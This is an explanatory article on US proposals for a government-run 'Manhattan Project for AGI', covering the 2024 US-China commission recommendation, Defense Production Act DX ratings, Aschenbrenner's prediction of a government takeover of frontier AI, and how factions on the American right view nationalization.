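# Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI and their reception on the American right

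## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would mean

A Manhattan Project for AGI is a proposed crash program, funded and directed by the US federal government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any other country does. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Advocates see China as the rival. The name comes from the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made such a program its first recommendation. The Trump administration has since launched the Genesis Mission, a narrower program for AI in science, and the American right disagrees about whether the government should go further.

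Part of that disagreement is about substance, and part of it comes from people using one name for quite different plans.

### The wartime project

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. Physicists had warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. After more than two years of committee work, he gave the Army Corps of Engineers the job of building one. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer promoted to general for the post, took command in September 1942. The Army and its contractors built plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reactors to make plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and a laboratory to design the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They tested a bomb in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan that August. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took control at the start of 1947.

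About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak in mid-1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, counts 125,310 contractor employees in the busiest month, less than two years after the bomb was mostly an idea on paper. Turnover was high, and construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers in an average month, so he estimates that around half a million people took part before the war ended, or one American in 250.

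The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Very little of that paid for the physics that films and biographies emphasize. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) attributes 63% of the spending through 1945 to Oak Ridge, 21% to Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of the total went to construction rather than operations. It was mostly an industrial project, and its main product was a system of factories for making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that explode in a bomb.

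Published conversions to present-day money differ because they use dollars of different years and different price indexes. Brookings's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts the spending through 1945 to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Wellerstein uses an index of labor costs to convert the same sum to $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The GDP deflator gives about $27 billion in 2025 dollars. It tracks prices across the whole economy, so it suits a project that bought a wide range of goods and services.

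These figures don't show how large the project was relative to the American economy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts spending in the peak year at 0.4% of gross domestic product and 1% of the federal budget. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Arden Berg and Anson Ho calculate that 0.4% of GDP would now be about $122 billion a year, more than the $99 billion at which they valued all the AI training hardware in the United States. A "Manhattan-sized" AI program could therefore mean $27 billion in total or more than four times that every year, depending on the comparison used.

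### What people borrow with the name

Calls for a new Manhattan Project are common, and most use the name only to mean a big government investment. Wellerstein objected to this in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. He listed calls for Manhattan Projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, and argued that anyone who took the comparison seriously would have to include the rest of the project's history.

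People who invoke the Manhattan Project in the AI debate usually mean more than its level of spending. They also mean its urgency, arguing that a rival may build AGI first and that ordinary budgeting and procurement are therefore too slow. The original project is a slightly awkward precedent, because it shows that a program started to win a race can continue for other reasons. Germany never got beyond laboratory work, and the American scientists sent to investigate had concluded this by late 1944. The project continued, and its target shifted from Germany to Japan.

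The Manhattan Project's secrecy would be harder to copy. Wellerstein treats secrecy as the policy that shaped everything else about the project. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, and fewer than a dozen people considered how the country should use the weapon. Secrecy also hid the cost overruns. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, had guessed $400 million, a fifth of the final bill. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite the secrecy. A commission that publicly asks Congress to fund an AGI program has already departed from this model, since security officers in 1942 would have silenced anyone who made such a call.

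The Manhattan Project also had a single chain of command. Groves could settle disputes between laboratories, choose sites and demand scarce materials, and he answered to a small committee. People who worry about private executives controlling very powerful AI find this the most attractive part of the history, while those who worry about government control find it the least attractive.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the last borrowed feature, industrial contractors. The government owned the plants, but companies built and ran most of them. DuPont ran Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos under a contract with the War Department, partly because leading physicists refused to join the Army. Advocates can therefore cite the Manhattan Project as fairly for having private firms do the work as for having the state own the result.

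Berg and Ho define a Manhattan Project for AI more tightly, as a project that the US government starts, that pools private computing power, and that spends a share of GDP like that of the original Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program. They deliberately leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on companies, two of the questions that divide the right most.

Unlike the atomic bomb in 1942, AI already has a commercial market, and this difference matters more than any of these choices. The Congressional Research Service, writing about energy policy, asked whether a program had a single clear goal and who would use its product, and both tests apply well to AI. The bomb project had one goal, and the government was the only customer. Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, sell to businesses and consumers around the world. A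 program that took over their work would also take over a commercial industry, which Groves never had to do.

### AGI and superintelligence

The goal is also less clear, because researchers have no agreed test for AGI, whereas a bomb can be tested by detonating it. If AGI means matching people at *all* cognitive tasks, a system has to be as good as they are at research, management and law as well as programming. The commission's own definition is stricter still. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a lower bar. It uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on *most* cognitive tasks, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them.

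These definitions differ so much that two officials could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether the country needs a crash program to reach AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some people, including Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, have suggested that current commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. If they are right, the race to build AGI first is over, and a national program would need another goal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions.

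Superintelligence means AI much more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. Genewein and colleagues define it more concretely as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Several advocates of a national project care about AGI mainly as a step toward superintelligence, which they regard as too dangerous to leave in private hands. They expect AI that can do AI research to shorten the gap between the two.

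### Degrees of government involvement

Between a government that buys some software and a government that runs the laboratories lie several intermediate steps. In rough order of how much control a company gives up, they are:

1. **Buying services.** An agency offers a contract, and the company may refuse it. The Pentagon buys aircraft from Boeing on these terms.
2. **Priority orders.** The government moves its own orders to the front of the queue. Groves fought for high priority ratings during the war so that he could get scarce materials. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from 1950, now gives the president a similar power. Its top label is the DX rating, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others.
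3. **Compulsion.** The government orders a company to do something it has not agreed to do. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the DPA to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators.
4. **Equity stakes.** The government becomes a part-owner through shares, with or without voting rights. It took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.
5. **Ownership.** The government takes over a company or its key assets, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947.
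6. **A single state-run program.** The government brings the work of many organizations under one command, as it did with the atomic bomb.

*Nationalization*, in the strict sense, is the transfer of a company or its key assets to the government. *Soft nationalization* is growing government control over private companies through contracts, orders, security rules or partial stakes, without full ownership. No single act marks the point where regulation becomes soft nationalization, and opponents of a measure will naturally place that point earlier than its supporters do.

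The list is only roughly in order. A small non-voting stake may bother a company's managers much less than a priority order that delays every other customer. The wartime project doesn't match any single item on the list, because it placed ordinary contracts with companies under a single command.

So two people can both ask for a Manhattan Project and want different things. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that made the 2024 recommendation, told Axios in an interview for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," and he left the details to the executive branch. Taken at face value, this would make the government a customer of those companies, perhaps a very large one.

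Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something much more drastic a few months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, the core researchers to move to a secure site, and the government to end up in charge. He also discusses contracts, saying the project need not involve literal nationalization and comparing it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The formal arrangements could look much like Kuiken's, but the result would be a single national program that companies would have little room to stay out of.

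The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank influential among Republicans, has even published a plan under this name that isn't a race. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes research into how powerful AI might go wrong, with participating companies holding security clearances. The phrase alone therefore leaves open what the program would build, who would own it, and whether a company could refuse to take part.

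### The groups on the American right

Four groups on the right answer those questions differently.

*China hawks* put strategic competition with China first and will accept a large federal role to win it. UnHerd (2025) traces them in part to the first Trump administration, which issued the first executive order on AI in 2019. It distinguishes them from the accelerationists, who mainly want AI companies to move fast with few restrictions. Both groups talk about beating China, but they disagree about trade. The American Conservative, in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, notes that committed AI enthusiasts such as David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while hawkish think tanks such as the Hudson Institute oppose it.

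*Free-market conservatives*, including libertarians such as the Cato Institute, oppose government ownership or direction of industry. Most elected Republicans hold a milder form of this view. The American Conservative describes them as generally in favor of business and growth and against regulation, without strong views on AI in particular. Technology investors who have moved right don't fit easily into this group. According to the Washington Examiner article *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade*, their concern with China leads them to favor closer ties between leading companies and the government, which a traditional libertarian would distrust.

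*Conservatives who expect AGI soon* reason that if machines will match human experts within a few years, existing rules and institutions won't work for long, and the state's relationship with the companies becomes an urgent question. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works at OpenAI, wrote that "we are living through a takeoff", and meant it hopefully. People who share this forecast may still disagree about how large a role the government should have, with some concluding that only the state can handle such a technology and others that nobody should hand it to the state.

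The *populist right* distrusts large technology companies and favors using government power against them. Its best-known figures are Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, who warns of "technofeudalism", rule by a few rich technology owners. It is uncertain how many voters they speak for. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that a group called Humans First claims to represent Trump's base, while people familiar with the administration say it has no influence in the White House. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the populists nonetheless helped to defeat an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to one to remove the measure from a bill.

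Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Transformer places Senator Ted Cruz with the libertarian technologists, while The American Conservative places him with the moderates who balance competing interests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Obscurity by Design* (2025), which draws on more than thirty interviews, reached a similar conclusion about Republican arguments over China. It treats the camps as schools of thought, with many people at the intersection of two. Views on public ownership are especially mixed. The American Conservative finds both supporters and opponents of government stakes in AI companies among AI's religious and populist skeptics and among its most enthusiastic backers.

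## The 2024 recommendation to Congress

The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000. The commission studies how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security and reports to Congress every year with recommendations. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who hold public hearings and receive some classified briefings. The commission has a staff of analysts, but it can't fund programs or write rules.

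Congress doesn't have to follow the commission's advice, or even vote on it. Lawmakers often do nothing with it, according to a trade-law briefing titled *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*. But in 2017 the commission proposed changes to how the government screens foreign investment, and Congress adopted many of them the following year, according to the commission's own *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025).

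### What the commission asked for

The AGI proposal, about 130 words long, is the first of ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations in all. The commission submitted the report on November 19, 2024. All twelve members voted to approve it, but they voted on the whole document, so the result doesn't show how many of them would have ranked the AGI proposal first or included it at all.

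The commissioners ask Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The word "acquiring" leaves the program's central aim vague. It could mean that the government owns an AGI system outright, buys access to a company's system, or perhaps only makes sure that an American company gets there first. The commissioners later describe the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which is different again, because a country has to keep working at leadership for as long as it has rivals, even after it has acquired AGI.

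Their definition of AGI has two halves that don't match. The first is the usual one, systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". The second adds that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did every job as well as a competent professional would pass the first half and fail the second, which is close to what most people in the field call superintelligence. The definition is also the finish line of the race, so an official in charge of the program wouldn't know when to declare it finished. (Some early quotations, including the one in The Washington Times (2024), have "usurp" where the executive summary has "surpass".)

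One of the recommendation's two specific requests is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding to go with it. Congress usually provides funds a year at a time, and an agency generally can't promise a company money that Congress hasn't yet provided. Multiyear authority would let an agency sign contracts covering several years. This could matter for AI because a data center takes years to plan and pay off, and a company will more readily build one for a customer that has committed to using it. The commissioners would spend the money on "leading" AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". That wording favors the largest existing firms over a new government laboratory, although it doesn't exclude one.

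The other request is for the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the most concrete part of the recommendation, and it could affect many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### How a DX rating works

The government uses its power to prioritize defense orders through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which gives each order a rating of DO or DX. A supplier must put a DO-rated order ahead of ordinary commercial orders if that is necessary to deliver it on time, and must put a DX-rated order ahead of both.

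Suppose a factory makes ten large electrical transformers a year, of the kind that connect data centers to the power grid, and has already sold all of next year's. Three will go to a utility that is replacing old equipment, one to an Army base under a DO rating, and six to commercial customers. A cloud company working on the AGI program now orders four, DX-rated, for delivery by June. With few exceptions, the factory must accept the order. If it can't make the extra transformers in time, it must delay other customers' orders, starting with those of the utility and the commercial buyers and, if necessary, the Army's. It also passes the rating on to its steel mill, which must rearrange its orders in the same way. The cloud company still pays for its transformers. The utility gets its transformers late, and the law protects the factory from lawsuits over the delay.

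In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a Hyperdimensional essay from the week of the report, Dean Ball, who joined the Trump administration the following year, considered what a DX rating could cover. Besides transformers, he listed every graphics processor Nvidia sells, the processors already running in American data centers, the AI companies' models, and the services of firms that collect training data. He noted that a DX rating doesn't let the government seize anything, but he thought that applying it to everything an AGI program might need would come close to a command economy for those goods.

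How many other customers a DX rating would push aside would depend on the program's budget. The rating applies to orders, which someone has to pay for, so a program with little money would displace few customers. A well-funded program would be unlike any normal use of the rating, because the Pentagon has usually kept DX ratings for a short list of individual programs, such as ballistic missile submarines, and the commission wanted one for a whole industry's supply chain.

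A rating also changes only which orders are filled first and doesn't speed up production. If nearly all AI orders carried the top rating, it would no longer help anyone decide which of them should go first. Early in the Second World War, American officials gave out so many high ratings that the ratings no longer showed which orders should go first, and officials had to allocate steel, copper and aluminum directly. For AI, the main effect would be to move scarce equipment from everyone else to AI companies. That might be worth doing if the race is real and close, but the commissioners don't discuss who would have to wait.

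### What they left out

The recommendation also includes no budget, no completion date and no agency to run the program. It doesn't specify who would own the resulting system or who could use it. It contains no safety rules, although human experts would find it hard to check a system that surpassed all of them at every task.

Ball's own list of unanswered questions is more practical. He asked whether the leading companies would have to merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether the many foreign citizens on their staffs could stay. He also asked whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it. He pointed out that the government would be starting a joint project with several companies that its antitrust lawyers were investigating, including Google, which it was trying to break up.

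The proposal is especially hard to judge because it has no budget. Ball guessed that it could mean hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years, which would have been enormous for a federal program but less so next to what the industry was already spending. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by one of the commission's analysts, cites Bloomberg estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2025 alone. If the program had mostly paid these companies for what they were already building, it would have shifted the cost to the government more than it sped up the work.

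The commissioners gave much less guidance on the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI than they did in their fourth key recommendation, on export controls. That recommendation includes a 30-day deadline for sending license details to Congress, calls for a task force with its own budget and staff, and lists the departments that should join it. Recommendations to Congress are often short, and one could argue that a commission should set the goal and leave the details to lawmakers, but these commissioners didn't always do so.

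### Kuiken and Schriver's case

The idea came from a Democratic appointee, Michael Kuiken. He had worked in Congress for two decades, partly as national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who then appointed him to the commission, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Republican appointees also voted for the commission's report, and one of them, Jacob Helberg, became one of the proposal's most prominent advocates.

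Axios interviewed Kuiken in February 2025 together with Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair and a Pentagon official in Trump's first term. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He thought the United States should act decisively before it had proof, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. A few weeks before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model close to the best American ones, which made his argument look stronger than it had in November.

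Kuiken's argument treats the project as insurance. It requires only that China might be trying to build AGI and that coming second would be very harmful. At the hearing where the commission presented its report, he had said that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got there first. The Washington Times quoted the remark without any explanation of why the disadvantage would be permanent. If a country that came second could catch up within a year or two, as DeepSeek seemed to be doing with existing models, the case for insurance would be much weaker. The argument could also justify the project indefinitely, since a lack of evidence about Chinese progress can always mean that the progress is secret.

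Kuiken compared the contracts he wanted with AI companies to those of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. He didn't say in the interview whether the government or a company such as OpenAI or Google would own the finished system.

He came closest when Axios asked about the risk that people might lose control of AGI. He replied that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's, and that people would have to confront risks along the way. The answer suggests that he pictured the government holding the system, not just buying services. It doesn't address the risk Axios raised, because if nobody can control a system, it makes little difference which government built it.

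Schriver called for a race but was relaxed about regulation. He thought the administration wanted to free companies to do their work but wouldn't refuse all rules as the technology developed. He worried more about complacency. He also valued the timing of DeepSeek's success, which came while the new administration was considering tighter export controls on chips. Such controls slow a rival down without requiring a national project or an agreed definition of AGI.

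### Criticisms of the document

Ball suspected that the recommendation was a late addition. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, even though it ran to nearly 800 pages and had a detailed section on AI competition with China. The recommendation was also written in a different style from the rest. He tentatively concluded that some of the commissioners were testing how the public would react.

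The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the same report and found a handful of references to AGI, all in passages making the recommendation. The two counts agree, because the commission prints its recommendations more than once. In the executive summary's introduction, the commissioners don't mention AGI and list AI as one of several industries that China wants to dominate, alongside aviation, batteries and robotics.

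Kuiken's account supports half of Ball's theory. One member brought the idea to the others, and it apparently didn't grow out of the staff's research. But he and Schriver were still promoting it three months later, while commissioners took the report around to lawmakers and officials, so its author, at least, meant it as more than a test of opinion.

Lovely's other complaint was about the report's technical competence. He wrote that it refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, since ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5. He also found places where the text confuses ChatGPT with the models behind it, and one that calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". Another passage describes generative AI as transmitting algorithms into text and images, which he took to be a garbled version of a definition from the consulting firm McKinsey. These errors don't affect whether the United States should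 try to build AGI first, but they suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had read the draft closely, which is a fair criticism of a document that proposes a wartime effort to build it. The mismatch in the definition of AGI, which Lovely also noticed, is more serious because it affects the program's purpose.

Lovely's strongest criticism was that the commission, which had a staff of China specialists and access to classified briefings, had made a race to AGI its first recommendation without publishing evidence that China was racing. Helberg had told Reuters that it was, but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. The goals of China's main AI plan, from 2017, are to become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030 and to build an industry worth one trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion. Lovely read these as ordinary targets for industrial growth. He didn't claim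 to have proved that China wasn't racing, and a 2017 plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024.

The commission's own staff have since made the premise look weaker. Luong's paper, from March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with what Chinese officials call "general AI". Luong explains that officials use the Chinese term, which is easily translated as "artificial general intelligence", for broadly capable systems that need not equal human intelligence. She writes that they mainly want these systems to raise productivity in factories and other industries. In her account, China expects to lead through cheap, open models that spread everywhere, while American companies are betting on the most powerful model. She leaves open whether Chinese leaders prefer this strategy or have settled for it because of a chip shortage. A month later Kyle Chan,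 a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was more definite, telling a House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

Chan was describing the Chinese government, but at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, has openly made AGI its aim, and a company could build it without a state plan. That is a reason to watch Chinese companies closely, though it is different from the government race Helberg described.

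### What followed

The commission didn't repeat the proposal in the public part of its 2025 report. The most similar of that year's 28 recommendations is "Quantum First", a national goal to lead in quantum computing by 2030. Its reasoning is very similar to Kuiken's. The commissioners presume that China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break codes, and is probably hiding its best work, and they warn that being first could bring an irreversible advantage. This time, however, they set a date, chose three fields of application, proposed a new institute to write the software, and explained their reasons at some length.

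Another 2025 recommendation borrows directly from the Manhattan Project's arrangements by proposing a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run. An eighth recommendation, on competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so USCC may have privately asked for an AGI program again.

By November 2026, when USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair. The AI recommendations that drew attention, however, were about other things. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes a plan to require an independent security review of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before Americans use them in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also describes a proposed rule that companies selling advanced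 AI chips to China certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. This rule is a milder answer to the problem the DX rating was meant to solve, because it would keep scarce chips for American buyers without ranking those buyers. Radio Free Asia mentions no AGI program, but its summary doesn't cover all 30 recommendations.

Congress hasn't created the program, but it addressed AGI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee must study how AI might develop toward AGI and what rivals are doing, and work out how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and keep humans in control of them. This work is meant to prepare the Pentagon for AGI that someone else may build, and the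 provision gives the committee no money or contracts to build AGI itself. The committee's report is due in January 2027.

In its second key recommendation of 2024, the commission asked Congress to end the exemption that let packages worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free. Trump, who wanted higher tariffs anyway, suspended the exemption for all countries in August 2025. An AGI program was harder to start because it needed new money from Congress and a decision about who would be in charge.

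By the autumn of 2026 the debate in Washington had also changed direction. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which the main argument was over whether to slow frontier AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, and company executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so supporters of binding safety rules did no better in Congress than supporters of a crash program had.

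## The argument that government will take over frontier AI in any case

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the government would end up in charge of the most advanced AI, whatever officials and executives wanted at the time. Five months later, the commission treated a national AGI project as something Congress could accept or decline.

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then started an investment fund for AGI and published his 165-page essay series alongside it. The fund gave him a financial interest in people taking AGI seriously, but no obvious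 financial interest in a government takeover.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The relevant chapter of *Situational Awareness* reads more like a story than a proof, but its argument comes down to five steps:

1. Superintelligence will decide who has military power. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
2. Officials will come to believe this. They will watch AI improve in large, visible jumps, and at some point they will see a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself.
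3. Private companies can't keep superintelligence from foreign spies. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has in effect stolen the model, and only the intelligence agencies can help a company withstand China's best efforts to do this.
4. Private companies can't provide a legitimate chain of command for something this powerful.
5. The government will therefore take the lead, probably between late 2026 and 2028.

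Aschenbrenner gave unusually specific dates. He expected shocking advances by about 2025 or 2026 and a somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. He predicted that once the project began, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expected AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

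He was much less specific about the legal form. He expected something subtler than literal nationalization, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, AI companies and the government. After the dangerous period, the companies could develop civilian uses on their own, as Boeing did by turning its bomber technology into the 707 airliner. He noted that this would be a remarkably private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors may make parts of a nuclear weapon but never possess a complete one.

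*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment of the essay, describes the plan as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. This goes further than Aschenbrenner's own wording, but it has some basis, because a company in such a joint venture could keep its shareholders and still lose the power to decide what it builds.

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project, and called this main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He separately thought that such a project was the least bad option, because leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse. But he wrote that governments have poor incentives, that he would almost never want them heavily involved in technology, and that he wasn't confident the project would be competent. Readers can accept his prediction without sharing his preference, and vice versa.

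The chapter doesn't clearly separate its prediction that the government will step in from its claim that it should. Poor security and the lack of a proper chain of command are reasons why the government *should* step in. They support the prediction only if officials find them convincing and act on them, and governments often fail to do things they have good reason to do. Aschenbrenner answers this mostly by asserting that officials in Washington will agree with him once superintelligence is clearly a matter of national security.

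### Does military importance lead to government control?

Some critics accept Aschenbrenner's claims that investment will be enormous, that AGI will arrive and that it will be important in war, but reject his conclusion that the government will take over its development. They point out that the same reasoning would have led people to expect a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war, yet private companies did most of the work to develop it and still produce most of it. Steel, explosives, engines and computers have similar histories. The government bought these things, often without being the largest customer, and kept secret only the last few steps of turning them into weapons, so a rival can know all about jet engines and still be unable to build a B-2 bomber.

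On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because the government controls so much of their production. The dispute is then whether AGI will resemble a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it is finished, or electricity, which is useful only when combined with many other things. If AGI is like electricity, the military can guard its own applications and leave the rest of the industry alone.

The comparison with electricity has a serious weakness because a thief can steal a frontier model, unlike a power station, by copying a file. Training the model takes a huge and expensive cluster of chips, but running a stolen copy takes far less. If a thief can skip the expensive step, the government has a reason to guard frontier AI that never applied to electricity or steel.

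Recent models also need less additional work to become dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that gives such a model only to selected partners has already conceded the central premise of state control. The essay adds that this doesn't make full nationalization imminent.

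One of Aschenbrenner's historical examples supports a milder conclusion than the one he draws. He mentions that the B-29 bomber, the most expensive American weapons project of the Second World War, cost more than the atomic bomb. Boeing built it under contract. A technology can therefore be vital, urgent and extremely expensive without the government running its development as it ran Los Alamos.

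### Will officials wake up, and what will they do?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to wake up to AGI as abruptly as it did to Covid in the spring of 2020. In early March New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He sees the same early complacency in the history of the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first reactor, waited months for $6,000 of government money, and for much of 1941 the American uranium committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

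The government reacted late to both the atomic bomb and the Covid-19 pandemic and then spent enormous sums, but only the bomb led to a government project. In the pandemic, the government paid vaccine makers in advance and helped with manufacturing and distribution, but the companies stayed private. So even if AI causes the kind of sudden alarm that Covid did in March 2020, officials might respond with very large contracts rather than a takeover.

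RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that put participants in roughly the situation Aschenbrenner imagined. They received intelligence reports that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. The participants focused on finding out what was happening in both countries and on building a framework for working with companies. This is weak evidence of how a government would act, since people in an exercise don't feel real fear, but the scenario included most of the events he expected to prompt a government takeover.

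The real demonstrations have started on schedule. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists looked back on Mythos and wrote that scenarios it had long debated as hypotheticals now looked much less hypothetical. There is less evidence of the Chinese crash program that Aschenbrenner thought likely by this stage. Participants at a meeting on AGI risks held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against describing the competition as a symmetric race. Fear of China is the most likely reason for a government takeover, and officials will find one harder to justify if China isn't visibly trying to build AGI too.

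### Would a government project be more secure?

Aschenbrenner thought that security alone required a government project. Others also doubt that the companies are secure. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study of how such a program might work, concludes that Chinese and other foreign spies have probably already penetrated the leading AI companies.

But *America's Superintelligence Project* also shows why a takeover wouldn't solve the problem. Data centers contain many parts from Chinese suppliers, and a national project that used these parts could build Chinese surveillance or sabotage tools into its most sensitive sites. Taiwan makes and packages most of the advanced chips. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, too long for an urgent project.

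A rival can also keep up without stealing weights. Anthropic blames China's closeness to the frontier on evasion of chip export controls and on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Moving researchers to a secure site would stop neither. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest here, wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, neither of which requires the government to run an AI company. It believes these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

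The argument still supports a weaker conclusion. Companies probably can't protect superintelligence from a determined state without help from intelligence agencies, and this help would come with vetting, monitoring and restrictions on staff. The government would then have a lot of control, though this can fall well short of a single project.

### The Burkean argument

Aschenbrenner aims his argument about the chain of command at people who would normally distrust the state. He calls it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. The American constitution, the courts and the tradition that generals refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for more than two centuries. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably meant OpenAI's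 nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

He adds that the armed forces could already seize power. Americans guard against this with a single chain of command subject to legal and political checks, not by letting many companies keep their own nuclear arsenals. He thinks the radical proposal is to let a company's chief executive hold military power and hope that the executive is benevolent.

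This argument works well against company boards, but it isn't clear that the old checks would hold against a government with superintelligence. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that an executive planning a coup wouldn't need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same is true of a president, who would need fewer soldiers and officials. Generals can protect the public by refusing illegal orders only as long as the orders have to go through them. American institutions have a long record of restraining leaders, but all of those leaders depended on many other people.

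Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem. He wants Congress involved, unlike in the 1940s, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances should be. Burke would probably have found that alarming, since he distrusted new concentrations of power and new institutions. Many conservatives now have the same worry about the state.

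### Soft nationalization

The rival prediction is soft nationalization, in which the government gradually gains control of AI companies without needing to own them. People who hold this view expect each new national security worry to lead officials to use another policy lever, and they think these levers together will usually give the government enough control.

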